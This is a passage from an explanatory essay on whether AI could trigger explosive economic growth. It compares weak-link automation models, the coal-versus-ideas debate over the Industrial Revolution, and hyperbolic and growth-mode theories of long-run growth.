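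But making labor cheap would matter so much because every industry uses it. The more serious part of Saint-Andre's objection is that labor includes hundreds of kinds of workers, such as nurses, florists, plumbers and police officers, and a machine that replaces one kind may be useless for the rest. AI would have to do all their jobs to make the whole 65% cheap.

### Weak links

AI that does only some jobs is one more cheap input with a limited share of spending. Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to it. If tasks with a share s of spending become unlimited and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

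(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same results as the energy and labor examples. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, because estimates of how easily capital replaces labor mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they think individual tasks are harder to replace than that. The choice makes an enormous difference:

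| What becomes unlimited | Share of spending | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Energy | 6% | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| All work a person could do remotely | 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All labor | 65% | 1.6 | 2.9 | 23 |
| 95% of all tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited software would make the economy only 1% or 2% richer, which may help explain why AI's success at programming has had so little effect on economic growth. Even AI that did all remote work perfectly and in unlimited amounts would raise output by only about a fifth in Jones and Tonetti's preferred case, because everything else people do would still limit output.

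These figures are too pessimistic, however, because they assume the replaced workers stay idle. Suppose remote work, other work and capital each receive a third of income. If AI takes over all the remote work and the people who did it become equally good at the other work, the supply of that work doubles. Output then doubles if σ is 0.5, and rises by about 48% if σ is 0.3. Retraining every accountant as an electrician would take years and would not always succeed, so the actual gain probably falls between the earlier figures and these.

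With σ at 0.5, automating all remote work would raise output by roughly 50% to 100%, while cheap energy would raise it by much less. Spread over ten years, the gain from automation would add about 4 to 7 percentage points to annual growth. No rich country has sustained growth that fast in recent decades, but even a doubling of output falls far short of a singularity-like transformation.

AI could also speed up research, and research could then automate more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that faster growth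 requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

The simulation relies on rough measurements. To find out how much work machines had already taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate when each one became automated. On these estimates, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

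In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The comparable figure in what Bayesian Investor describes as Jones's fastest scenario is 13%. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each side takes weak links. Economists and AI researchers could agree on every formula here and still disagree about how soon AI will do the last third of people's work.

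### When the weak link is physical

The last tasks to need people may well be physical. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) shows what would happen if computers could do these too. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing unless more of that work is done or its price keeps rising, and gives producing food and energy as likely examples. If computers can do all bottleneck work, output eventually grows as fast as computing power. Some jobs, such as live performance, could stay with people without slowing growth. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines physical work requires, and he treats energy and computing as a single bundle.

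Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops the assumption that physical work is as easy to automate as thinking. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that many things that are easy for people, such as walking across a cluttered room or picking up a cup, are hard for machines, while the reverse is true of calculation and logic. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, machines can take over all mental work after 11.5 years but need about 92 years for physical work.

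The 80-year gap depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If computing power doubled every ten months, as the stock of AI chips has done recently, mental work would take about 3 years and physical work about 22, shrinking the gap to less than 20 years. All these dates are only illustrations, since Bara's imaginary economy has the equivalent of just 500,000 full-time workers.

Bara also considers physical tasks that machines can never do. If physical work has a weight of β in production, growth is

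growth of output = (1 − β) × growth of computing + β × growth of physical work

If β is 0.5, computing grows by 20% a year and physical work doesn't grow, then output grows by 10% a year indefinitely. Growth stays this high despite the permanent bottleneck because the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means more computing can always make up for a shortage of physical work. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

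Cost may also slow automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, point out that AI can become able to do a task long before it is the cheapest way to do it. They cite an estimate for visual tasks, such as inspecting products, which found that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Thompson and colleagues add that materials, space and energy could still limit growth after machines had replaced all human labor. Cheap energy would then matter more than it does today. In the example, if labor became unlimited while energy and capital stayed fixed, energy's share of spending would rise from 6% to about 17%. Making energy unlimited too would then add about 21% to output, more than three times as much as if energy had become unlimited before labor did.

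## Coal or ideas: what started the Industrial Revolution

An economy's weak link can change, and before the Industrial Revolution it was land, because nearly all food, fuel and raw materials came from fields and woods whose area hardly grew. Britain escaped this limit between about 1760 and 1860, and historians still disagree about whether coal or new ideas made that possible.

Both sides of the argument about AI and abundance can claim the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. If cheap coal started it, very cheap solar or fusion power might start a similar transformation. If it began because people got better at inventing things, AI is the closer parallel.

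The Industrial Revolution was certainly a break from earlier slow growth. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), incomes in Britain and Sweden hardly grew between the early 1300s and 1700, despite innovations such as windmills and the printing press. Over the past 200 years, incomes there have grown by around 1.5% a year.

### How coal replaced land

The historian E. A. Wrigley made the best-known case for coal. In a column for VoxEU, he points out that the great economists of the time, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, thought lasting growth was impossible, and with good reason. Wool, leather, timber and the charcoal that smelted iron all came from the land. Even mechanical power came mostly from people and animals, who ate what the land produced. The economy depended on the yearly growth of plants, which capture less than 0.5% of the energy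 in sunlight, so producing more of one thing usually meant producing less of another.

Coal is stored plant growth from the distant past. A country that burns it can use more energy without taking land from farmers. Wrigley's figures for England and Wales, in thousands of terajoules a year, show how far this went:

| Decade | People and draught animals | Firewood | Coal | Total, with wind and water | Coal's share |
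|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 36 | 21 | 7 | 65 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 60 | 22 | 84 | 169 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 63 | 23 | 141 | 231 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 76 | 19 | 409 | 517 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 118 | 2 | 1,689 | 1,835 | 92% |

Coal use rose more than 240-fold in three centuries, while the population grew five and a half times.

British wood could not have filled the gap. Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, think historians overrate coal, but by their own figures an acre of managed English woodland yields only as much energy each year as 0.87 tons of coal. Households burned about 22 million tons a year in the 1860s, so replacing that coal would have taken 25 million acres, nearly all of England's farmland. Industry used almost twice as much as households, which brings the total to about 72 million acres. Bovari and Court (2020), in *Energy, Knowledge, and Demo-Economic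 Development in the Long Run*, cite an estimate by Paolo Malanima that by 1900 coal was saving land equal to 14 times the area of England and Wales.

In an essay for Cato Unbound, the science writer Matt Ridley summarizes the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation of why Britain was the first country to use coal on this scale. London grew rich through trade, which raised wages. It also grew so large that firewood became expensive, and merchants found it profitable to mine coal in Northumberland and ship it south. The mines made energy very cheap in the north of England, while labor was expensive, so a machine that burned a lot of coal to save a little labor could make money there before it could anywhere else. *Factor prices and induced technical change in the industrial revolution* supports Allen with British data for 1700–1914, which suggest that firms adopted labor-saving technology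 largely in response to changes in the relative prices of labor, capital and energy.

Kenneth Pomeranz compares Britain with China, which he considers just as ready for an industrial revolution. Britain's coal was near its cities, while China's was far from the workshops of the lower Yangzi. Britain also had colonies, and imported cotton, unlike wool, needed no pasture at home. In his account, coal and overseas land let Britain grow beyond what its own land could support.

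### Useful knowledge and respect for business

Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, attributes the Industrial Revolution to a change in knowledge. He distinguishes knowing a recipe that works from knowing why it works. Before then, craftsmen had plenty of recipes and scholars had theories, but neither group learned much from the other. Inventors wasted effort on perpetual motion machines because they didn't know why such machines were impossible.

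From the sixteenth century, scientists began to insist on exact measurement and repeatable experiments, and scientific and practical knowledge started to improve each other. Research on vacuums and atmospheric pressure helped engineers improve the steam engine. Mokyr thinks sustained growth began in Britain because it also had many skilled artisans who could turn a drawing into a working machine, and a Parliament that made it harder for privileged groups to block change.

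Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half of the prize for a 1992 model of "creative destruction". In the model, the firm with the best product earns a temporary monopoly profit, which gives other firms a reason to invent something better. This describes how innovation keeps an economy growing, but it doesn't explain why that growth began in eighteenth-century Britain.

The spinning jenny, an early invention of the Industrial Revolution, fits Mokyr's account poorly. Its inventor, James Hargreaves, was a tinkerer, and Econlib notes that his machine did not rest on any broader scientific principle. Ridley argues more broadly that theory has usually followed practice, from cotton weaving to software. But improvements made by tinkering can stall, so science may have mattered more for later inventions than for the earliest ones.

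Some of the evidence fits Mokyr's view well. Bovari and Court cite research showing that French cities with more subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, an Enlightenment reference work, grew faster once France began to industrialize. This doesn't prove that knowledge caused the growth, because educated people might have preferred promising cities. Schooling for the wider population seems to have mattered less. Around 1800, British adults were about as literate as the French and less literate than the Dutch.

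In the debate that includes Cato Unbound's *Coal Is the Wrong Materialism*, the economist Deirdre McCloskey argues instead that the modern world began when people started to grant merchants and inventors dignity and liberty. McCloskey rejects many other causes, including foreign trade, legal institutions and coal. Gregory Clark replies that such attitudes have come and gone in many societies over thousands of years, so they can't explain why the Industrial Revolution happened only once and so recently. Ridley suspects that McCloskey has cause and effect partly reversed, because tolerance is also a result of wealth and invention.

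### Cotton without coal

Clark also makes the most forceful case against coal, arguing that it can't explain why all the improving industries started to improve, because so many of them didn't depend on it. Most of the early growth came from textiles, and water could drive the mills. Horses were enough for building canals and pulling the new threshing machines. The British had resurfaced 21,000 miles of road by 1830 without needing coal, and better sailing ships accounted for most of the fall in international transport costs before 1850.

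Clark and Jacks estimate each industry's contribution to national productivity growth by weighting its productivity growth by its size, much as in Hulten's theorem. Coal mining made up only 1.6% of GDP between 1760 and 1869, and its productivity rose by about 0.1% a year, so it contributed 0.002 percentage points a year. Cotton's productivity rose by 3.1% a year and contributed about 0.2 points, a hundred times as much. Output per person in the 1860s would have been at least 23% lower without the textile revolution, but only 0.2% lower without any improvement in mining.

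But this comparison concerns improvements in mining, while Wrigley's argument is about having coal at all, so Clark and Jacks also imagine a Europe without coal. They calculate that relying on firewood from the Baltic would have roughly doubled the cost of fuel, costing households about 2% of GDP in the 1860s and industry at least another 4%. A country could bear those costs and still have cotton mills.

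The 6% figure is probably too low. It depends on Baltic wood staying at about the same price, but Clark and Jacks only show that the forests of the Baltic and Canada could have replaced the coal that households used, and they acknowledge that much higher demand would have made wood more expensive. An input's small share of spending is also a poor guide to the effect of losing it, as the oil crises showed. Bovari and Court object that the calculation leaves out how coal, iron and steam engines supported one another.

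Steam engines replaced waterwheels mainly because owners could put them in towns, where the workers were, and run them when rivers froze or flooded, according to a study by Andreas Malm that Bovari and Court cite. These advantages made steam more useful than its price alone suggests, but they mattered most after the cotton industry had taken off.

### What started growth and what kept it going

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly explaining different things. When Clark pressed him, Ridley conceded in Cato Unbound that cheap energy played only a small role in starting the Industrial Revolution, but he holds that coal kept it from fading. He argues that earlier bursts of invention and trade in Phoenicia, Greece, Italy, China and Holland had all ended, and that Britain's would have been another "flash in the pan" without coal. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize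 in Economics*, similarly writes that no earlier period of growth lasted more than a few generations.

Wrigley takes nearly the same position. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, he is concerned more with why growth did not quickly end than with how it began. He argues in *The Path to Sustained Growth* that the yearly growth of plants could never have supplied enough energy for railways or for making iron and steel on a large scale. Clark accepts that coal became important later in the nineteenth century.

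Ridley overstates one detail. He writes that coal became cheaper the more people mined, but Clark and Jacks find that its real price near the mines rose slightly. The real price in London fell by nearly half because shipping costs and taxes fell. Ridley's argument requires only that the price didn't rise much while output multiplied, which was true of coal.

Mokyr's theory is also largely about what kept growth going, so coal and science are rivals mainly as explanations of the second stage. Even there, both explanations could be right, because better engines made coal much more useful but would have run short of fuel without it.

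The timing suggests that coal was a condition of the Industrial Revolution rather than its trigger. According to Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, coal overtook firewood in England in the early seventeenth century, when it was used mostly for heat. By 1700 it supplied half of the country's energy. Its use grew by about 1.7% a year from 1560 to 1800, and by 2.8% a year over the next fifty years. Coal had overtaken firewood at least a century before the cotton mills, so if it alone could have set off an industrial revolution, one would probably have started earlier.

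This is somewhat uncertain because historians disagree about when growth started. Estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues show output per person roughly doubling between 1560 and 1800, while Clark's show a rise of only 22%. If Broadberry's figures are right, growth began to pick up after 1660, soon after coal overtook wood, which makes it more likely that coal started it.

The steam engine is a stronger candidate for the trigger than coal. Until the early eighteenth century, coal could provide only heat, and motion still came mainly from muscle. The steam engine turned heat into motion. It was too late and too rare to explain the first cotton machines, but it may have triggered the larger second stage, when growth spread from textiles to most of the economy.

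### Two models that combine coal and ideas

Stern, Pezzey and Lu (2020), in *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, model how a shortage of wood could have led people to invent machines that used coal. Their economy has two sectors, one of which runs on wood and the other on coal. Total output is

Y = [γ·W^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where W and C are the outputs of the wood and coal sectors, γ is a weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between their products. The supply of wood is fixed, while people can buy any amount of coal at a constant price. Stern and colleagues do not assume that coal is a better fuel or that coal-burning machines are easier to invent.

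With σ set at 4, buyers switch readily between the two kinds of goods. An input that becomes abundant therefore gets a larger share of spending and can come to dominate the economy, unlike in the earlier examples, where σ was below 1.

In the model, population growth makes wood scarce and expensive. Buyers switch to goods made with coal, inventors see a bigger market for coal-burning machines, and the new machines make those goods cheaper still. With ten times as much wood, people are almost twice as rich in 1560, but 73% of workers are still in the wood sector in 1900, compared with 4% in the main simulation. If the population never grows, the economy hardly changes. It can even stagnate forever if wood is plentiful enough and σ is above about 3.8, just below the chosen value of 4.

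Coal-based growth was therefore not inevitable, and plentiful coal would not have been enough without a shortage of wood. Stern and colleagues call their support for Allen and Wrigley partial. They assume a society where inventors respond to prices and can profit from their work, which is much of what Mokyr and McCloskey try to explain. They also chose some of the model's parameters to fit British history, yet growth in the model still speeds up later than it did in Britain. The model shows only that coal could have had a central role.

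Clark and Jacks provide good evidence for Stern and colleagues' main assumption, that the price of coal stayed nearly constant. Landowners charged mining companies only about 10% of the price of coal at the pit, and they would have demanded much more if they had expected the easily mined coal to run out. Clark and Jacks conclude that coal output could have expanded at any time before 1760, so something else must have changed. Stern and colleagues start from the same fact about coal supply, but in their model an industrial revolution occurs once wood becomes scarce.

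Bovari and Court include more of the ideas side. In their model, parents choose how many children to have and how much to educate them. Workers improve their methods through practice, firms pay for research, and major inventions such as the steam engine arrive at random, more often as knowledge grows. Wood gets more expensive as the economy approaches the limit of its supply. Bovari and Court fit the model to British history and run it 10,000 times for each scenario, changing one thing at a time:

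| Change | Output per person in 1900 | Output per person in 1950 | Delay in reaching the 1850 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal costs ten times as much to extract | 35% lower | 21% lower | 44 years |
| Major inventions spread ten times more slowly | 18% lower | 22% lower | 13 years |
| People learn from practice ten times more slowly | 45% lower | 51% lower | 60 years |

Expensive coal delays growth, but the economy later makes up some of the lost ground, whereas with slow learning it keeps falling further behind. Bovari and Court conclude that coal was a catalyst that affected the timing and size of the Industrial Revolution, not its root cause.

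The conclusion is plausible, but the table isn't a fair comparison of coal and learning, because a tenfold rise in the cost of coal and a tenfold fall in the speed of learning aren't meaningfully equal changes. A smaller fall in the speed of learning might have done less damage than the expensive coal.

Bovari and Court also use the model to compare Western Europe with China. China's simulated growth looks much more like Western Europe's if wood is harder to get, people learn ten times faster and general productivity is 30% higher. They take this as support for Pomeranz's emphasis on resources. But they changed all three at once and left China's coal as it was, so the result is weak evidence on whether distant coal held China back.

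### The Dutch Republic and Song China

Both sides have difficulty explaining why the Dutch Republic didn't have the first industrial revolution. In the seventeenth century it had high wages, a large trading fleet, and plenty of energy from peat and windmills. It also respected merchants and tolerated unusual ideas. Clark points out that the coalfields of north-east England were as close to Amsterdam as to London, so the Dutch could buy coal for little more than people in southern England paid.

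Allen's theory offers an answer, because coal was cheap only near the mines. In the 1740s the best coal cost about 4.5 shillings a ton to dig and nearly 23 shillings in London. An early steam engine that wasted most of its fuel could pay for itself beside a pit but lose money in Amsterdam. On this view, the Dutch could buy enough coal to heat their homes, but it was too expensive to make an inefficient engine worth improving.

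The Dutch are harder for the ideas side to explain, because they had much of what McCloskey describes before the British did. Ridley blames long, exhausting wars for the end of their golden age. He may be right, but that would mean neither good attitudes nor plentiful energy could sustain growth without some protection from invaders.

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) had printing, gunpowder, the compass, paper money and coal-fired ironworks. It was probably the most inventive society of its time. It also had better access to coal than the later China that Pomeranz describes, because its early capital was in the north. Invaders took the north in 1127, and the Mongols later conquered the rest.

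Song China shows that coal and clever inventions don't quickly produce an industrial revolution. Its ironworks used coal for heat, as England did in 1650, but nobody there built a practical engine that turned heat into motion. Mokyr would say that its craftsmen lacked a theory of atmospheric pressure, while Allen would say that labor was too cheap to make such an engine worth building. Because Song China was invaded, we can't know whether either obstacle would have lasted.

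### Whether AI resembles coal, the steam engine or knowledge

Coal transformed the economy because it replaced land, whose supply was nearly fixed. In a rich country today, the closest equivalent of land is labor, so AI and robots that could do people's work would play the role coal once did. A new energy source like fusion would mostly replace older ones, such as coal and gas, whose supply can already expand. In this respect, AI is more like coal in the Industrial Revolution than fusion is.

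AI works more like the steam engine. *Economic Growth with Energy* (Alam, 2006) distinguishes two jobs that workers do, turning food into motion and directing energy to useful purposes. Engines took over most of the first job, and AI could take over the second by turning electricity into decisions, much as the steam engine turned heat into motion.

Malanima estimates that in 1900 coal provided England with as much mechanical energy as almost 290 million workers, about twenty times its actual workforce of 13 or 14 million. Yet output per person grew by only 0.8% to 1.9% a year in the second half of the nineteenth century, partly because every engine and loom still needed people to direct it. This is good evidence that even an enormous supply of energy doesn't produce explosive growth while control remains scarce.

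AI resembles the growth of knowledge if we compare them by how people make inventions. The Nobel Prize summary suggests, based on Mokyr's work, that AI could strengthen the feedback between knowing what works and knowing why. A system that reads every scientific paper and helps run a factory could pass lessons between science and the factory floor much faster than eighteenth-century lecturers and craftsmen did.

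But in Mokyr's theory, knowledge alone is not enough to start an industrial revolution. Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter remained a drawing because nobody could build it, and AI's designs will also need skilled workers or capable robots. Using those designs will also require permission, since people whose jobs or privileges depend on an old technology have often tried to block its replacement.

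## What the long record of growth suggests about the next jump

Britain's Industrial Revolution is a single case, so we can't tell from it whether jumps in growth have a common cause. A longer record includes at least one more jump, the arrival of farming, and perhaps a third, the spread of humans. Some people think growth has moved in steps, from one steady pace to a much faster one. Others think it has sped up smoothly along with population, because more people have more ideas. Growth could accelerate sharply again under either view, but the two views suggest different causes.

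### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly fixed interval. He fits a formula to estimates of world output over two million years and gets three of them:

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
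| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

(The mode before hunting is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.)

In this account, a new mode begins as a small sector that already grows fast. It hardly affects overall growth until it makes up a large part of the economy, which then grows at that pace too. Hanson's example, like J. Storrs Hall's, is scientific publishing, which grew at an industrial pace long before the economy did. The stock of AI chips and solar generation are growing far faster than the economy today, so both are candidates for the next mode. But Hanson warns that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

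If the next jump is as large as one of the last three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum gives a wider range of a week to a month, based on a speed-up of 60 to 250 times. But the article also says that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, and that speed-up would shorten 15 years to between about three weeks and three months. The week-to-month range seems to come from the 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson thinks industry is still approaching, which gives nine days to five and a half weeks.

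Hanson's formula implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but Open Philanthropy reports that it only doubled. Three weeks to three months is therefore the safer estimate, from his method, of the economy's doubling time after the next jump.

Even that range depends on the formula. Hanson also tried adding up four modes, which fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that version the past jumps vary much more in size, and the next doubling time could be from about three weeks to four years. His dates for the next mode are even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as much growth as the modes before it, the next one would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075.

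The jump might come with little warning. Hanson simulates one that starts in 2041 and leads to an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks. In the first year, the growth rate rises by only 6%, for example from 4% to 4.24%. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### A curve that reaches infinity

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) sets out the only two assumptions the smooth account needs. The first is that a person's chance of having a useful idea doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so technology improves faster when there are more people. The second, from Malthus, is that when better technology produces more food, people have more children until they are as poor as before, so population grows with technology. If land earns a third of income,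 technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size. If N is the number of people and C is a constant, then

growth rate of N = N / C

The number of people added each year is the growth rate times N:

dN/dt = N² / C

It is easier to see where this leads by following 1/N instead of N:

d(1/N)/dt = −1 / C

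Each year, 1/N falls by the same amount, so it reaches zero on a definite date, t*. At that moment N is infinite:

N = C / (t* − t)

This curve is a hyperbola, given by Sandberg's equation with φ equal to 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If C is 180 billion and the population starts at 3 billion, it grows by 1.7% a year at first and reaches infinity in 60 years.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

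Those were roughly the numbers in 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years. According to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), they reasoned that fruit flies in a jar multiply more slowly as it gets crowded, but people cooperate, and get better at it as their numbers grow.

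Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke, because 13 November was his birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, notes that the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Doomsday could therefore still arrive as late as 2032, but with about 8.3 billion people on Earth and growth slowing, nobody expects it to.

The Malthusian assumption was the one that failed, because people chose to have fewer children as they got richer. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Open Philanthropy, and has since fallen by half. The paper had recommended halving the birth rate to avoid disaster, and the rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

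The forecast nevertheless stayed accurate until about 1993, a quarter of a century after growth peaked. This was partly luck, because the real population in 1960 was already about a tenth above the curve, and the curve took three decades to catch up. After that, the curve quickly rose far above the real population. For 2023 the formula gives more than 45 billion people, compared with an actual population of about 8 billion.

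The assumption about ideas still held in the 1960s. Technology kept improving, but the extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. Kremer's fuller model allows for this because people in it have fewer children once their incomes are high.

### Kremer's isolated regions

Kremer first tests whether the population grew faster as it got larger. In his figures, it grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600, and 2% a year in the 1960s. He finds the same relation in estimates by three other scholars.

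His second test is more original. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from one another. Almost no ideas passed between them for more than eleven thousand years. If more people produce more ideas, technology in 1500 should have been most advanced in the largest region and least advanced in the smallest.

The regions' levels of technology matched their order of size. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools, which Tasmanians lacked. On Flinders Island, people died out after about 4,000 years. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would have been 1 in 24 for the four regions where people survived and 1 in 120 for all five.

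Kremer's model also predicts how densely people should have lived in each region, once he has fitted it to the Old World:

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction is good for Australia and Tasmania but more than six times too low for the Americas.

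A ranking of four or five places is suggestive at best, because large regions had other advantages. Farmers in the Old World had oxen and horses to pull their plows, while the largest domestic animal in the Americas was the llama, and Australia had no farm animals. If energy drives growth, draft animals alone could explain most of the ranking. Tasmania is harder to explain that way. Its people ate much the same kinds of food as mainland Australians, yet they lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools, perhaps because a population of a few thousand was too small to preserve every skill.

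### Adding luck

A plain hyperbola can't account for setbacks like the Black Death or the fall of Rome, so David Roodman's 2020 model for Open Philanthropy adds random shocks that affect all later growth. It uses world output since 10,000 BC instead of population. In Kremer's simple model, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Roodman finds that doubling output raises its growth rate by only about 46%, but any fixed percentage increase per doubling is enough for output to reach infinity in finite time.

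In Roodman's simulations, the timing of the economy's takeoff depends heavily on chance. In one of twenty simulated histories, the economy takes off by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. When he starts the simulation from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could end in a boom or a collapse.

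The model's most useful feature is that it can be tested. Roodman fits it to the data up to a certain date and compares its predictions with the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a sharper break than smooth acceleration with ordinary random variation would produce, as Hanson would expect. Growth since 1990 has been slower than both the model and Hanson's formula predict.

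Roodman also tries a version of the model that includes natural resources, which sunlight renews and economic activity uses up. The slow build-up of resources brings the explosion forward by a thousand years, but the boom then exhausts them and output collapses. The acceleration still comes from technology. Doubling the workers, machines and schooling only doubles output, but doubling technology as well quadruples it, which leaves far more to reinvest. Roodman considers AI the most plausible channel for another explosion.

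### Guesswork about the ancient world

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) finds very little support for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel mainly objects to the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

The output figures are no more reliable. Hanson (2000), a later version of the growth-modes paper, explains that the economist Brad De Long derived them from population estimates, using a relation between population growth and income that held from about 1850 to 1950. Hanson, Kremer and Roodman therefore largely fit different curves to the same guesses.

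Errors in these guesses can make a slowdown look like a speed-up. Kremer puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rises from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true number in AD 1 was 50% higher, growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%. Estimates for AD 1 are too uncertain to rule that out.

Garfinkel's second objection is that a single change of pace around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. His third is that Kremer probably exaggerates the role of invention in early growth, because farmers could also feed more people by clearing land or planting crops already grown elsewhere.

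In reply, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the estimate for AD 1 is probably too poor to use, but says that this removes only one of the reasons to believe in long acceleration. He adds that a theory of separate steps should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more numbers to adjust (eight in Hanson's formulas, compared with two or three in a hyperbola). And after 1500, when the data improve, growth picked up over several centuries instead of in one step. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth.

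Christiano is right about the adjustable numbers. But the good data cover only one transition, and a single slow step looks much like part of a smooth curve. Even proponents of hyperbolic growth disagree about which periods it fits. *Hominid evolution* (2010) finds that one hyperbola fits fairly well from the Stone Age to modern times, while *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds a fit only from about 1700 to 2000.

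### More minds or more energy

If people with ideas drove growth, falling birth rates broke the loop between population and technology. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this cancelled the singularity and AI could bring it back by turning money into researchers. The new loop could run much faster than the old one, because raising a researcher takes more than twenty years, while copying a trained AI model takes minutes. Even so, growth would accelerate only if the supply of researchers grew faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

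The historian Ian Morris has the best numbers for the rival explanation, that energy caused the jumps. He estimates how much energy each person used per day, including food, fuel and animal power, in the most developed parts of the West. His figures are about 4,000 kilocalories for Ice Age foragers, 31,000 for the Roman Empire at its height, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000. The two big increases came with farming and fossil fuels, which is where Hanson puts his jumps. If energy caused both, the next jump should come from the next great source of energy, such as fusion or very cheap solar power.

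Yakovenko also credits fossil fuels. He finds that population growth suddenly became about four times as fast around 1693, and that carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But the timing doesn't fit well, because his figures cover the whole world and England was unusual in getting half its energy from coal by then. New crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, are a more likely cause of the early surge. Carbon dioxide would also rise with population if population growth drove fuel use, rather than the reverse.

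Morris's figures also pose a problem for the energy explanation. Energy use per person hardly changed between Roman times and 1800, while the world's population grew about fivefold. Nuclear fission is another problem for it, because fission produced no jump.

The explanations are easier to reconcile if we look at what people did with extra energy. In a Malthusian world, more food meant more children, who grew up to be workers and occasionally inventors. Farming therefore increased the supply of energy, labor and ideas together. Cheap electricity has no such effect today, because people don't have more children when electricity prices fall. A new energy source could restart this feedback loop only if machines used electricity to supply labor and ideas, which would require something like AI.

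### The rise of humans and the arrival of farming

People who expect AI to transform the world often compare it to the rise of humans. A fairly modest change in the brain gave one species control of the planet, although many other animals were stronger. Hanson's figures fit the comparison in one respect, since human numbers doubled about 150 times as fast as brain size had. (The energy side can point to fire and cooking.)

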